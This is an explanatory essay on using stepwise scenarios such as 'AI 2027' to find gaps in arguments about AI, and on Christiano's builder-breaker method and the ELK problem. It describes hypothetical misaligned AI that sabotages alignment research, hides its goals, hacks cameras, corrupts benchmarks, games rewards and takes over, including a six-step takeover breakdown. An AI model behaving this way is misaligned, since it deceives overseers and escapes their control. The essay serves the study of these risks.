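# Writing stepwise concrete scenarios to find gaps in abstract arguments about AI

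## What a stepwise scenario is and why people write them

A stepwise scenario is a written account of how a situation develops from the present, in which each step must follow plausibly from the one before. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) write scenarios about the coming years that describe which company builds which system, how governments respond, and what the outcome is. Much of the debate about AI relies instead on abstract arguments that move from general premises to a conclusion without naming the events that would lead to it.

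Here is a common abstract claim: if AI systems become more capable than people and have goals of their own, they will end up in control. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote out one way in which that might happen. Eli Lifland later went through the plot with the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Shortened, it runs like this:

- Early 2027: AI systems at the leading American company, a fictional firm named OpenBrain, come close to doing all of its programming. China steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI, and closes the gap to a few months.
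- Later in 2027: staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it in line. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and decides to keep racing. The AI then builds its own successor and gives it the same goals.
- 2028: robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China strike a deal to end their race, and neither government knows that its AI has other aims.
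- 2030: people still sign the approvals, but AI systems run nearly everything. They kill almost all humans with a biological weapon.

A newcomer can do little with the one-sentence claim except agree or disagree, but can object to this version at particular points. They might ask whether the committee would really carry on after an employee had leaked the warning signs to the *New York Times*, or why the AI would wait until 2030. Lifland's answer to the second question is that the systems are in no hurry and hold off until they are nearly certain that they could survive without people. That answer may be wrong, but a newcomer can argue with it.

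### The basic terms

Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Misalignment can be a matter of degree. Lifland describes a progression in which AI systems at first only do things that people did not want, and later have goals that differ from their makers' and act against those makers.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027*, going from automated programming to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task) takes about a year. Takeover, by contrast, is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control against the will of humans. One can happen without the other, and *AI 2027* has a second ending in which takeoff happens but the American systems turn out to be aligned.

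Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. It often differs from the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. *AI 2027* had a similar gap between its lead author's median and mode. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team worked. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading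 the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

A hidden assumption is one that an argument needs but its author does not state. "We must win the race against China" depends on the assumption that the winner will control what it builds. In the story above, the American company has a lead of a few months, but the lead does Americans no good.

A mechanism is missing when someone claims that one thing leads to another without explaining how. Kokotajlo's announcement of a 2021 writing session, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, gave sample criticisms that show both this fault and unstated assumptions. In one, an imagined author has twenty nations promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI, and the critic asks for the mechanism: "could you say more about why and how?" The other, "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?", exposes the author's unstated assumption that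 the US government would not intervene.

### A short chronology

In March 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published two short failure stories in *What failure looks like*. In the first, the world slowly goes wrong because AI is very good at whatever people can measure (reported crime, for example, rather than actual crime). In the second, influence-seeking systems behave well until a crisis from which people can no longer recover. He returned to the subject in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he presented as the latest in a long run of gradually improving stories, and in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023).

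On 25 and 26 June 2021, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held the online workshop that Kokotajlo had announced. He organised it with Katja Grace. Participants wrote short future histories called "vignettes", criticised the implausible parts of each other's drafts, and then revised their own.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, posted in August 2021, came out of that workshop. It is a future history of 2022 to 2026, written one year at a time. He promised a continuation, but OpenAI hired him the next year and it never appeared. He left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

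The project published *AI 2027*, the promised sequel, in April 2025. It gives month-by-month detail and draws on separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and AI goals.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade. The project presents it as what should happen.

### Four uses of a scenario

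These works look alike on the page, and their authors wanted different things from them.

One reason to write a stepwise scenario is to test an argument. The first purpose that AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists is to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions, especially views on which humanity dies out and proposals meant to keep it safe. Someone who holds a view tries to write the story it implies. If they can reach the ending only through a step they don't believe, they have found a possible gap in the view.

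Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* partly because he thought serious discussion of the future was too abstract, with talk of economic growth rates and types of takeoff but very little about what happens in any given year. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year until an intelligence explosion. Although people argue at length about slow and fast takeoffs, Shlegeris admitted that he did not know how to write even one consistent, plausible trajectory except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

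A scenario written to test an argument doesn't have to be probable, because one believable route is enough to show that the conclusion could come about. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, and Christiano wrote in 2019 that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Failing to find a believable route is weaker evidence against the conclusion, because the writer may have missed one.

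It is less clear how much detail the test needs. Kokotajlo found Christiano's stories helpful but wanted more detail, since they give no dates, durations or numbers. The ending of Christiano's 2019 post was also vague. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the wording led readers to picture a catastrophe without any AI-controlled military force, although Christiano himself thought AI systems would end up with one. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state.

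Some people write scenarios to forecast events. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". Readers can later compare a scenario of this kind with what happened, and its writers have to worry about probability in a way that someone testing an argument does not. Lifland told Filan that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. They knew that many single details were unlikely. For the AI's eventual goals, they picked the option they thought most probable and, as he recalled, gave it perhaps 10% or 20%.

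Picking the likeliest event at every point also distorts a scenario. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary does, so a writer who always follows the best guess produces a future without surprises. Over five years, though, a 3% monthly chance yields 1.8 such events on average, and the chance of none is only about 16%. A realistic forecast therefore has to include some individually unlikely events, and Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably included too few. He also recognizes that critics can point at each added event and call it absurd.

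Planners in government and business often write scenarios to prepare for several possible futures without having to pick one. This is called scenario planning. A good recent example is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government published in June 2026 for use across its departments.

The method goes back to an earlier set from 2023. Working with more than 70 experts, the office chose five factors that were both very important and very uncertain, and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each one. This gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, making six factors: capability, distribution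 and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, little economic gain, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Freely available models nearly catch up with closed ones, and misuse spreads |
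| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Many cognitive workers lose their jobs, and profits go largely abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race pushes safety aside, and misaligned systems gain control over critical systems |

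The office gives no likelihoods and says the scenarios are not predictions. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that a department can test its own policy in each one. Comparing the pairs in the table helps with this. For example, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. A department that planned only around AI capability would miss that difference.

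In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues used a similar method for the Centre for Future Generations and also produced five scenarios, meant to inform decisions under deep uncertainty.

Sets like these are designed for breadth and are less good at exposing a missing mechanism. The British narratives describe how each of the six factors stands in 2030, with a few dated events, such as a market correction in 2028. In the summary of Take-Off, AI systems have accidentally acquired concealed goals during training and already hold significant control over critical systems. The summary doesn't explain how the goals led to the control, which a sceptic would want to see. The office does encourage policy teams to supplement the common set with more specific narratives of their own.

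People also write scenarios to persuade. Lifland acknowledged this motive, saying that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument does, and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get critics to say specifically where they disagreed. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

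*AI 2040* is meant to persuade. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Semafor described it in July 2026 as advocating a temporary pause arranged jointly by the United States and China.

The uses overlap in practice. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, but that he had tried to guess what would actually happen. He acknowledged that *AI 2027* also entertains and alarms people, and that the team had Alexander rewrite it several times to make it more engaging. This doesn't make the forecast worse, but convinced readers cannot easily tell whether the reasoning or the prose persuaded them.

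### Errors found, or views made vivid

From here on, this report focuses on using scenarios to test arguments. Christiano wrote in 2021 that his views about alignment might very plausibly change as he thought concretely about stories. *AI 2027* likewise reports that writing out the whole picture raised new questions and sometimes made a possibility seem more or less likely than before. Both accounts come from people describing their own method, who can be expected to find it useful, so they leave room for doubt about how well it works.

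Readers have found gaps too. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* admired the detail but listed political assumptions that the plan leaves implicit. It seems to require that by 2028 American leaders see AI as a race with China towards superintelligence. AI safety researchers see it that way, but the commenter thought politicians don't. The commenter also pointed out that the plan has no scenario in which the US government takes over the AI companies. Objections like these are much easier to make when a scenario specifies a date and a government.

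But Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's 2019 post, worried that a vivid story about one danger can make it seem to readers like the main danger, or the only one. A wrong scenario can feel as real as a right one, probably most of all to its author, who has spent months with it. This raises the question of whether spelling out the steps finds errors in an argument or only makes a view more vivid to its writers and readers.

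## How writing step by step brings out gaps in an argument

Whether a scenario exposes errors depends a good deal on how its author writes it. Daniel Kokotajlo explained his procedure at the top of *What 2026 looks like*, his 2021 future history. He wrote an account of 2022, then treated it as though it had already happened and wrote 2023, and continued this way up to 2026. At each point he asked himself what would really happen in the situation he had just described.

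He claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible than his, not that his was probable.

### One year at a time

The chatbots in the story show how one year leads to the next. In 2022, companies tune language models to hold conversations, and people pay for them because they are fun. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk to one regularly, and some ask it about its feelings. A chatbot that gives the same person two different answers embarrasses its maker, so companies train their chatbots to answer consistently. Chatbots that deny having feelings bore their users, so the ones that do well talk about their pains and pleasures and a future in which humans and AIs live in harmony. Some companies try to forbid this, and users find ways around the ban.

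Kokotajlo said in a 2025 interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that he wouldn't have thought of any of this without going year by year. Someone who starts from the general claim that people will grow attached to chatbots has little reason to work out how the companies would respond.

Each year in the story builds on the one before, so mistakes also carry forward. Its AI systems learn in 2025 to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts, and the useful AI assistants of 2026 grow out of the same technique. AI actually first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, and Kokotajlo later added that it had happened in a less general way than he expected. Useful assistants did arrive, but they came from a different technique.

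Kokotajlo wrote forwards because, he observed, most authors work backwards: they know how the story ends and arrange events to get there, while real events have no ending to reach. Suppose an author has already decided that her story will end in a takeover. She needs the company's safety team to fail, so she can make it fail without asking how likely that was. An author working forwards doesn't need any particular result from the safety team.

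The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* in the same way. The team started with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote each following period until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again.

An author who writes forwards still relies on their own beliefs to decide what counts as plausible. When Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story, he thought advanced AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029, and he later described the story as flesh on the bones of the trends behind that view. His unfinished draft for 2027 contained an AI takeover. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take twenty years or more had agreed with the published part without noticing where it was heading, and he invited them to name something that would stand in the way. Such a reader has found a gap in their own views, because either some year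 in the story or their own timeline is wrong.

He also admitted that he had to make a lot up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that asking what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". In many places he thought what he had written seemed implausible, but he couldn't think of anything better and moved on. Those places may be the most useful result for someone testing an argument, because they show where a person with a general view of AI could not use it to work out what would come next.

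Other people can also correct a specific claim more easily than a general remark about, say, AI and propaganda. Kokotajlo had written that by 2024 most of America would get its news from sites like Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace, who had organised the 2021 workshop with him, told him that this was probably an exaggeration, because many Americans are over forty and get their news from television, radio and print. He added her correction to the text.

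### Testing a proposal

When the purpose is to test a proposal, the writer can no longer leave the ending open, because the task is to find a believable story in which the proposal helps. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, describes this version of the exercise. The project thinks that many proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) fail when someone tries to write such a story, and it lists six weaknesses the attempt can reveal.

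The simplest gap is that a proposal has no content. For example, someone might call for democratic, multinational development of AGI, which sounds good. When asked for a scenario, they may discover that they had little in mind beyond approval of democracy. They can then work out an actual proposal. The project adds that some people who call for multinational development do know what they mean.

Other proposals rest on a bad analogy, and the project's example is job retraining. The argument is that past automation made societies richer and workers who lost their jobs moved into new kinds of work, so governments should respond to AGI with retraining programmes as they did before. A stepwise scenario might start with AI that can do all knowledge work. Office workers might then move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The writer has to estimate whether there are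 enough of these jobs, and how long millions of automated researchers would take to solve robotics, after which the manual jobs would go too. The writer also has to ask what the companies that rent out AI labour would gain from speeding this up. The analogy fails because earlier machines couldn't also do the jobs that people moved into.

The scenario shows that the case for retraining depends on AI staying limited, which the person making the case may not believe. Retraining might still work well enough if AI turns out to be better than people at only some kinds of work.

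The third weakness the project describes is a goal whose consequences nobody has examined, such as winning the race to AGI against China. It quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what comes after the victory. If an American company reaches AGI with China a year behind, the United States could try to sabotage the Chinese programme by hacking, press the United Nations to ban rival systems, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. These are very different policies, and some could start a war. Someone who wants to win the race but can't choose among them hasn't yet explained what winning is meant to achieve.

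A country with a lead in superintelligence might not use it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares such a lead with the early American lead in nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to use that lead against the Soviet Union while it lasted, but it didn't. A lead is of little use to a country that is unwilling to act on it, unless the country's rival believes it is willing.

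### "Is the world in equilibrium?"

A writer who has already chosen a happy ending will be tempted to bend events towards it, usually by having somebody behave conveniently. The project therefore suggests asking at each step whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If it isn't, someone has an unused opportunity, and the writer must either let them use it or explain why they don't.

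In the AI race, for example, if everyone can see that America will have superintelligence three months before China, China has to either accept defeat or do something drastic, and Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility of attacks on American data centres. So a plan to win by a few months has to include a response to whatever China does when it sees that it is losing. Someone proposing a treaty has to deal with cheating, since countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways around the treaty.

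The project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, applies this rule. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writers simply assume that America chooses wisely, but they require its rivals to behave believably. China agrees to joint control of AI chips because it shares some of America's worries and because it is losing, so an enforced tie suits it. The writers assume that China cheats as much as it can and hides about 1.5% of its computing power. They calculate that this would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, and they base the plan's length partly on that estimate.

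A reader of the October 2025 post objected that the test breaks down with leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and shifting export controls seemed to follow ego or whim more than national interest. A reply in the AI Futures Project's comment section, apparently from one of the authors, accepted that the world isn't really in equilibrium but defended the test as a sanity check. If a plan works only when some major actor behaves against its incentives, that counts against the plan, though a writer may still argue that a particular president will be irrational in the way the plan requires. This seems right, but a leader's whim can also ruin a plan that passes the test, which is a reason to ask "what if?" questions about a finished scenario as well. The project suggests asking, for example, what would happen if a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if China had time to build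 its own chip industry.

Writing the events in order can also reveal that two parts of a plan don't fit together. The team found this when its scenario had America and China sign a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it.

The last weakness on the list is that a measure may miss the main problem. Laws that make AI developers liable for harm would do so in the scenario *AI 2027*. There, the leading American company has a system that speeds up its research fifty-fold, but it doesn't know whether the system is aligned. Its Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, and it gives up its lead if it stops. Liability law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't give the company a way to avoid both outcomes.

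A supporter of liability has two good replies. They may be worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts and police still exist to enforce the law and *AI 2027* is the wrong scenario to test against. Or they may see liability as one useful part of a larger package. The project accepts both replies. For modest measures, it suggests looking for a scenario in which the measure does matter, then asking how far the writer had to depart from the default story to get there. Its criticism applies to people who expect a race and misaligned systems but recommend liability anyway.

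Passing the test isn't enough to justify a proposal either. The project compares it to a building firm submitting a blueprint with its bid. The blueprint alone doesn't win the contract, but a client would be foolish to consider a firm that couldn't produce one.

### A worked example: from seeking power to takeover

The same method works on an argument about what AI will do. People often argue that a capable, misaligned AI would seek power, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and that it would get that power and take over because it would be more capable than people. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, complained to Filan that people talk of "some sort of AI takeover" without working through what it would look like.

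In this short form the argument has two moves. As a series of events it needs about six.

1. The system has lasting goals that its developers did not intend. What does it want, and how did it come to want that? The argument assumes that the system pursues the same thing from one situation to the next. In *What 2026 looks like*, the misaligned systems of 2024 are harmless: a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot stalls to make them longer, and the company notices and changes the reward. To get from there to a takeover, the writer needs to explain how training could produce an unintended goal that survives this kind of correction. The *AI 2027* team settled on a system that comes to value for their own sake the things that are useful for almost any goal.

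2. The system concludes that taking power is the best way to pursue its goals. What would it do with power, and how long would it be prepared to wait? An AI that wants only to finish today's task gains little from controlling a government, and its developers may shut it down if they catch it trying. So the argument assumes goals that are open-ended and reach far into the future. It also lacks a comparison, because the system might get more of what it wants by serving its developers well and receiving more responsibility in return. The goal that *AI 2027* uses nearly settles the matter, as a system that values power-like things directly will want more of them. But the difficulty has only moved back a step, since the story now needs one particular kind of goal.

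3. Its developers don't stop it. What do the staff see, and what do they do? It is easy to assume that the system hides its aims perfectly. In *AI 2027* it doesn't, and the missing mechanism is a reason for people to carry on after a warning. The story supplies one: the Chinese company is only a few months behind. *What 2026 looks like* supplies another. In its version of 2025, researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in certain contrived tests, but other tests give quite different results, so people can find evidence for whatever they already think. A sceptic can still ask why nobody with the authority to halt the work uses it.

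4. People give the system real authority. How does being clever turn into control over anything? The argument assumes that ability brings access. Nobody has to be hacked for this in *AI 2027*. The company and the government adopt the system widely because it is so useful, with perhaps some persuasion on its part. What the writer still owes the reader is an explanation of the pace. Large institutions tend to adopt new technology slowly, and here they hand over most decisions within about three years. The team's explanation is that each country fears losing to one that holds nothing back.

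5. Nobody else blocks it. What are the other companies, governments and AI systems doing in the meantime? The short argument has one AI and one humanity in it, which is a large assumption. *AI 2027* includes a second misaligned system, in China, and under the deal that ends the race, new chips will run only an AI that follows the combined goals of both systems. The chips go some way to explaining how the two systems could trust each other. A sceptic will also want to know why neither system would do better by exposing the other to the humans.

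6. Its control lasts. Could people take power back? The argument assumes that the system can manage without them, which means electricity, repairs and new chips. In *AI 2027*, robots that build more robots provide these from 2028 onwards. The missing mechanism is how industry could grow so quickly. A hardware engineer commenting on the project's blog thought this was nonsense: robotics advances one physical prototype at a time, he argued, and nobody can double the capacity of the leading chipmaker in a year, however good the software gets.

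These gaps don't refute the argument. *AI 2027* has some answer at every step, and a different route might need different steps. But the breakdown shows where the short argument has little support. The reasoning that power is useful for almost any goal applies only to the second step. The first step is a claim about what training does, and the remaining four depend heavily on what companies, officials and rival countries do. For those four, the only support in the short argument is that the AI is more capable than people.

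Someone who still believes the conclusion can now restate it with its conditions. A capable system will probably take over if training gives it lasting and open-ended goals, competition keeps its developers from halting it when they see warning signs, institutions give it real authority within a few years, rival systems don't oppose it, and machines can run an economy without people. This version is longer and much easier to attack. Believers can also use it to work out what evidence to look for, and sceptics can use it to identify which conditions they doubt.

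Two people who disagree can use a breakdown like this to find out where. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) describes an exercise in which participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then reviewed each other's work in groups of three. They asked, for example, when they would expect superintelligence if they had watched a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage, and asked similar questions about the chance of humans losing power and the chance of a good future. If a reader's answer changes sharply once they grant the fourth stage, the two people probably disagree about whether that stage will happen, and they can stop arguing about the other four.

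### What the method costs

The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have several drawbacks, one of which is that readers get stuck on details. A scenario follows one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so readers can't easily tell which parts the author is sure of or which parts the conclusion depends on. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance win the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and made a best guess without being confident that Vance would even run. A critic could spend an hour on that election without addressing anything important. The project tries to limit this with footnotes and with supplements that explain its reasoning. These make a long document longer, and the project recognises that busy officials need a list of main points they can read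 at a glance.

Writing a concrete scenario can also make an author surer of a view while they remain confused about the parts they passed over. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. The project's members expect some of this false confidence, but believe that writing a scenario still reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. They give no evidence for that comparison.

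The AI Futures Project worries most about anchoring, meaning that people plan for the one future that somebody has written down. On its *About Us* page, the project says that April 2027 is the last point in *AI 2027* that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, but the events that most readers remember come later.

One remedy is to write more scenarios with different starting points and branches. This has proved difficult, as a contest for alternative scenarios drew only about fifteen entries, most of them poor by Kokotajlo's account. Another remedy is to look for policies that don't depend on a single scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* identifies twenty policy options for Europe with all five of the centre's scenarios in mind.

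Neither remedy deals with the step that an author skips without noticing, though a reader can sometimes notice the gap. Kokotajlo marked down one contest entry because everything in it stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over, and he faulted others for skipping long stretches of time. He had the same difficulty himself. He stopped his 2021 story at 2026 because he found writing about takeover "difficult and confusing", and in 2025 he said that he had "chickened out". The short argument treats takeover as almost automatic, but Kokotajlo expected it and still couldn't write it to his own satisfaction.

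A skipped step is harder to notice in smooth prose. Late in *AI 2040*, people hand many of the hardest remaining questions to AI systems that are good enough at philosophy to answer them. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project team agreed that making AI this good at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished they had thought and written about it more carefully. The team had spent most of its time for a year on the scenario.

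Another reader of the October 2025 post argued that every concrete scenario assumes, without saying so, who is allowed to decide, who can overrule them, and who will obey without being forced. Authors may be especially prone to this kind of omission. An author who has a president halt all AI training has assumed that the president has the power to do so, and may never think of that assumption as a step.

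An author can find more of these gaps by having other people read the draft. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, and the project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast. Reviewers who share the author's assumptions will probably pass over the same steps, so it helps to include some who don't. The project's acknowledgments include Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the claim that AGI is close.

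## Using failure stories to test a proposed alignment method

While the AI Futures Project looks for a believable story in which a policy helps, Paul Christiano tests a technical method for aligning AI by looking for a believable story in which it fails. He described this procedure in a 2021 essay on his research methodology. The essay is about training algorithms and is separate from his better-known stories about how the world might go wrong.

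Christiano worries about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing it depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what large neural networks learn and how they behave in situations unlike their training. He wanted a method that would work however those facts turn out. It also had to be competitive, meaning that a developer who used it would get a system about as capable, at about the same cost, as a developer who ignored the problem. Without that condition, a developer could trivially avoid the failure by building a useless system.

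### The loop

Christiano's procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Propose a training method that deals with every failure he has thought of so far.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method still produces an egregiously misaligned system, or an uncompetitive one.
3. Add detail to the story until it contradicts itself or some known fact, or until he is fairly sure that further detail won't break it.
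4. If the story collapses, look for another. If it stands, change the method and start again.

His first example is training with human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they would show after any action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

In the failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than its raters. Some of its possible plans would gain it influence in ways that people can't recognise. One such plan is to take control of the cameras and show people a fiction. The fiction can look better than any future the AI could bring about, so the search picks that plan. Christiano then adds detail to see whether the story holds up. The AI might open a security hole that nobody understands by changing some configuration files, or recruit an outside attacker with a harmless-looking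 email. If its job is to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano finds no contradiction with anything he knows, so he concludes that human feedback can't handle the worst case.

One fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. But the AI's model of the world also covers things that no camera shows, such as the code running on a distant computer, and the AI may have learned that model in a way the assistants can't retrace in small steps. Developers who use the model then can't check for tampering off screen, but they fall behind if they refuse to use it.

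The next repair, called imitative generalisation, is to search only among models of the world that people can understand. In Christiano's story against it, an AI represents the world as atoms and reads the camera data directly from them. A person who adopted this model could predict the videos perfectly. Extra facts about which atoms make up a human being would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. The person still couldn't tell whether anyone had hacked the camera.

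This story turned out to be inconsistent because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates, and it can't simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then tried a more modest version in which the AI reasons roughly about some things but still uses concepts simpler than ours or alien to us. That version raised the same problem for the alignment method. A contradiction may therefore rule out only one version of a story, and the writer has to check whether a similar version survives.

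### Builder and breaker

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, where the loop became a two-player game. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used this game in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to work on the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out but doesn't show in its output.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that runs a vault protecting a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose video looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the diamond is gone. A builder proposes a way to get the AI to report this, and a breaker looks for a case where the proposal fails.

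In the opening round, the builder adds a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and trains it on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. The breaker proposes a test case in which the AI and its human overseers reason with different Bayes nets (diagrams of variables linked by probabilities). The builder says that training should produce a direct translator, a reporter that restates the AI's conclusions in human terms. The breaker replies that training might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data doesn't favour the honest one. If the diamond is stolen but the video still looks perfect, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

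The builder can still object that a scenario seems implausible, ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency, but can't reject a test case just because it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net, but a network that did would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so the method has to work in that case "regardless of how likely that is". The breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows better. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake makes a good test, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years doesn't, because people could argue about whether that is theft.

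The next rounds went as follows:

| Builder's proposal | Why it helps | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels what really happened | The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss | A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts spots those tricks, but misses any that depend on physics unknown to people |
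| AI assistants speed up science, so that people understand more | The labels now cover more advanced tricks | Training a neural network may be a cheaper way to gain some knowledge than doing science, so people can't catch up at a competitive cost |
| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | Their understanding now comes from an equally efficient search | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people can't use it to answer the question |
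| Training penalises complicated reporters | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The AI's own model may be so large that translating it is more complicated still |

Some of these counterexamples are hard for a builder to attack. The builder could respond to the second by trying to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything a neural network can. But the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the method is safe, and the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could discover a particular fact. Christiano and colleagues didn't see how the builder would catch the breaker in a contradiction.

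The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited outsiders to submit strategies. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, offered rewards for those that might survive counterexamples. ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and paid a total of $70,000 to eight of them. In a separate post, it gave one or two counterexamples to each of several ideas from other researchers.

### What one story can prove

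The builder claims that the method yields a safe and competitive system in every situation consistent with what we know. One coherent story in which it doesn't is enough to refute that claim, even if nobody thinks the story is likely.

The story does not show that the failure will happen. Christiano thought that the camera-hacking failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, a judgement based on his wider views about AI. The prize announcement likewise says that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". A method that fails in the worst case can also still be useful. Christiano himself helped to introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, which belongs to the family that his first story rules out, and companies have since built popular chatbots with it. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026),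 he predicted that the method "will probably break down at some point". That prediction needs support from evidence about real systems, because a counterexample can't show how likely a failure is.

A researcher can also narrow the claim that a method is safe. When every method seems bound to fail, Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world and discards the failure stories that violate it. The remaining claim is that the method is safe wherever the assumption holds, so someone must then check whether it does.

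If people search for a failure story and find none, how strongly that supports the method's safety depends on how good the search was. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its method has no failing case, and that its search would find a failing case half the time if one exists. If the search finds nothing, the team's confidence that there is no failing case should rise from 50% to about 67%. If the search would catch a failing case 90% of the time, it should rise to about 91%. Nobody knows the real catch rate for this kind of search. It is probably lower when the same researcher proposes the method and looks for failures, because they bring the same blind spots to both tasks. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. The best he hopes for is convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure, and he thinks experiments could still reveal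 problems after that.

### Objections

Many people told Christiano that his models were unrealistic. His stories involve networks that simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from axioms, and no real network would learn to do exactly that. He replied that powerful systems will probably take similar steps somewhere in their reasoning, and that he knew of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some part that behaves well, but less likely to behave well in every part.

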